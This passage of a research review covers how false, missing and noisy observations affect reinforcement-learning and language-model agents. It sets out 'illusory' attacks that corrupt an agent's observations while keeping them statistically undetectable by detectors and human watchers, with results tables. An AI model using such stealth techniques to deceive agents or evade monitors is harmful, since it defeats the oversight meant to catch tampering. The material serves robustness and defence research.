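Even if every episode makes sense on its own, the victim might notice that some situations have become too common. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task that starts in situation A one time in three and in situation B otherwise. An attacker who always reports the other situation cuts the victim's average reward from 1 to 0, but the victim then observes A two times in three. To stay hidden, the attacker can report B whenever the truth is A, and report A half the time when the truth is B. The victim then observes A one time in three, as usual, and its average reward is 1/6.

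The general definition compares whole sequences of observations and actions. Let $\rho$ be their probability distribution without an attack and $\rho_\nu$ their distribution under an attack $\nu$. An attack is $\epsilon$-illusory if it does as much harm as possible while satisfying

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. If it is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no test of the agent's observations and actions can detect it better than guessing.

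Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the victim agents an automatic detector, tuned to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. They compared perfect illusory attacks with SA-MDP, a standard attack trained to find the most damaging observations but not to avoid detection.

| Task | Reward without attack | Reward under SA-MDP | SA-MDP detected | Reward under perfect illusory attack | Illusory attack detected |
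|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 30 | 3.1% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −1,205 | 3.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | 6 | 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | 679 | 3.1% |

The detector flagged the illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes. People did no better than the detector. Ten participants watched short clips and marked 34% of the undisturbed ones as suspicious, 32% of those with a nearly perfect illusory attack, and over 80% of those with a standard attack. Staying hidden made the illusory attacks less effective, most of all in Hopper, where the victim kept 71% of its reward.

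Such an attack requires a good model of the environment and control over everything the agent observes. Even one sensor outside the attacker's control could reveal the difference between the imaginary pole and the real one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues do not discuss blinding, but their definition implies that an attacker who only deletes events can never be perfectly hidden. Until the first time step at which such an attacker might delete an event, everything goes as it would without an attack, so the true labels at that step have their usual distribution. The reported labels contain fewer events on average, so their distribution must differ. An attacker who can also add events can make up for each deletion, as in the task with A and B.

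In practice, blinding can still be hard to notice. Suppose a robot normally finds coffee in 10% of its episodes and an attacker hides every report of it. A single episode without coffee looks normal. The robot would need 29 in a row before the chance of such a run occurring without an attack fell below 5%.

An agent can more easily notice a missing report when its own action should have produced one. A Cookie World agent that repeatedly presses the button and never receives "button pressed" has good reason to suspect its detector. But if a robot steps onto an unfamiliar square and detects no coffee, it has no reason to suspect a fault, because most squares have no coffee. An attacker who blinds an agent is therefore least likely to be noticed when hiding something the agent had no reason to expect.

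### Random noise and chosen errors

Illusory attacks depend on well-chosen false observations, which random noise seldom produces. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested both random and chosen errors on teams of agents, using 18 tasks that involved robot hands, groups of small drones, traffic and electricity grids.

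The researchers disturbed observations in three ways. Gaussian noise adds random errors. At each step, a greedy attack picks the small change that most alters the agent's choice of action. A learned attack uses reinforcement learning to find changes that do the most damage over the whole episode. They applied each either to all agents, with a size limit of 0.1, or to one agent, with a limit of 0.2.

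Standard mathematics explains why a chosen error can do far more than a random one of the same size. For small changes, a network's output shifts by roughly $g \cdot x$, where $x$ is the change to its input and $g$ is a list of how sensitive the output is to each number in that input. If the input has $d$ numbers and the change has length $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{largest shift} = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \text{typical random shift} \approx \frac{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

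For a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, the chosen change is 84 times as effective.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared optimised attacks in CartPole under a size limit of 0.05. One left the victim with 485 of its 500 points, and another left it with 9.4. The size of an error therefore predicts its harm poorly, as did the share of altered labels in Nodari's tests of hidden reports.

Li, Mao and colleagues mainly report how well performance in one test predicts performance in another, not the average harm from each kind of error. Agents that did well without disturbances also tended to do well under mild ones, but this link weakened as disturbances grew more severe. How well a team coped with small errors in every agent's observations was also a poor predictor of how well it coped with a large error in one agent's. A team that passes a test with random noise may therefore fail when the errors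 are larger or affect only one member.

They also measured what happens after a disturbance stops by starting a new episode from the situation it had caused. In one drone task, two drones got close to their goals under a greedy attack on the observations, but the attack kept them from holding their positions. Drones that started from the disturbed positions without the attack reached their goals.

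In Symbol World, by contrast, the agent keeps the wrong instruction after a false label, even if all later labels are correct. The standard networks in the multi-agent study have no recurrent memory, so an observation error can have a lasting effect only by leaving the agent in a bad position. Even with recurrent memory, the test might miss a false memory, because a new episode normally starts with the agent's memory cleared.

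### When wrong readings help

Noise can even improve an agent's performance if the agent is already bad at its task. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) found this with the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four joints. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent must work out these dependencies by trial and error and move a target joint within 20 steps.

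In simulation, the language model GPT-4o chose which joint to move and received a written description of the joints' positions. With probability $p$, this description gave the opposite of the action's real outcome. Zenkri and Brock tested seven values of $p$ from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials per value.

The model solved 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) with correct descriptions. Its success rate peaked at about 20 of 30, roughly 2.85 times as high, at a flip probability of 40%, and fell at higher probabilities. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although picking the best of six noise levels probably exaggerates it somewhat.

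Zenkri and Brock attribute the gain to fewer repetitive loops. When the model tries a locked joint, nothing changes, so it receives the same description and tends to repeat the same moves. A wrong description may prompt it to try something else. They counted a loop whenever a series of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. About 80% of trials without noise contained a loop, and this share was about 26% lower at the flip probability where success peaked.

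This explanation is plausible, but the loop counts are weaker evidence than they seem. A trial ends when the model solves the puzzle, so successful trials are shorter and leave less time for loops. Anything that raised the success rate would probably also have lowered the number of loops. A better test would leave the descriptions correct and stop the model from repeating itself.

Random moves had similarly helped the Keys World agents that walked into walls. But the agents in Nodari's main experiments always succeeded without noise, so noise could only make them worse. GPT-4o failed more than three-quarters of its trials without noise, so it had room to improve.

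The Lockbox results can't show whether false or missing events were responsible, because Zenkri and Brock do not report the two separately. Flipping a joint's position in the description adds a movement that never happened if the joint stayed locked. If the joint did move, the flip hides that movement by showing the joint in its old position.

The idea for the simulation came from tests on a real robot arm controlled by a different model, o1. The model solved 8 of 10 trials whether it received colour images, images with depth or an exact description of the joints. But it reached that success rate after 11 steps with colour images and 15 with exact descriptions, even though it misread about 22% of outcomes from the images and 5% from the descriptions. With ten trials per condition, this is only weak evidence that misreadings helped.

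Zenkri and Brock note that both models come from one company and are no longer current. They also warn against treating the higher success rate as evidence of better reasoning. A simple strategy modelled on human behaviour solved every trial with exact descriptions, so the correct information did not cause the models' failures.

### What depends on the reward machine

In the grid worlds, false events do more harm than missing ones because the reward machine stores a false event and often has no rule for correcting it. An agent that acts mainly on its latest images doesn't have this weakness, and on Slide, blank images harmed it more than false ones. The large gap between the two kinds of noise in Cookie World is even more specific, since it also depends on the exact rules of that world's reward machine.

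Later observations matter both in grid worlds and outside them. The drones recovered once their observations were correct again, as Cookie World agents did when the detector reported a second button press. A second source of information, such as MetricMM's prediction or the observations a label is based on, also helps in both settings.

Unfamiliar inputs can also harm an agent, for reasons that have little to do with the reward machine. If the agent's network reads the sensors directly, a blank observation can do immediate harm even though it contains no false information.

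None of the studies compares how long successful runs took under the two kinds of error, so Nodari's finding that both kinds of noise slow successful runs by similar amounts remains untested in these other settings.

Agents with a less rigid memory are the hardest to predict. A recurrent network can carry a false observation forward but may also learn to revise it. A language model that keeps a record of its readings can compare an old one with a new one, though the Lockbox results suggest that it won't always use correct information well. To find out whether false observations have lasting effects on such agents, researchers would have to add objects to some images, remove them from others, and observe the agents after the images return to normal. Reichlin and colleagues did something similar by keeping a sensor blank for 3 or 10 frames in a row, but they did not do the same with false images.
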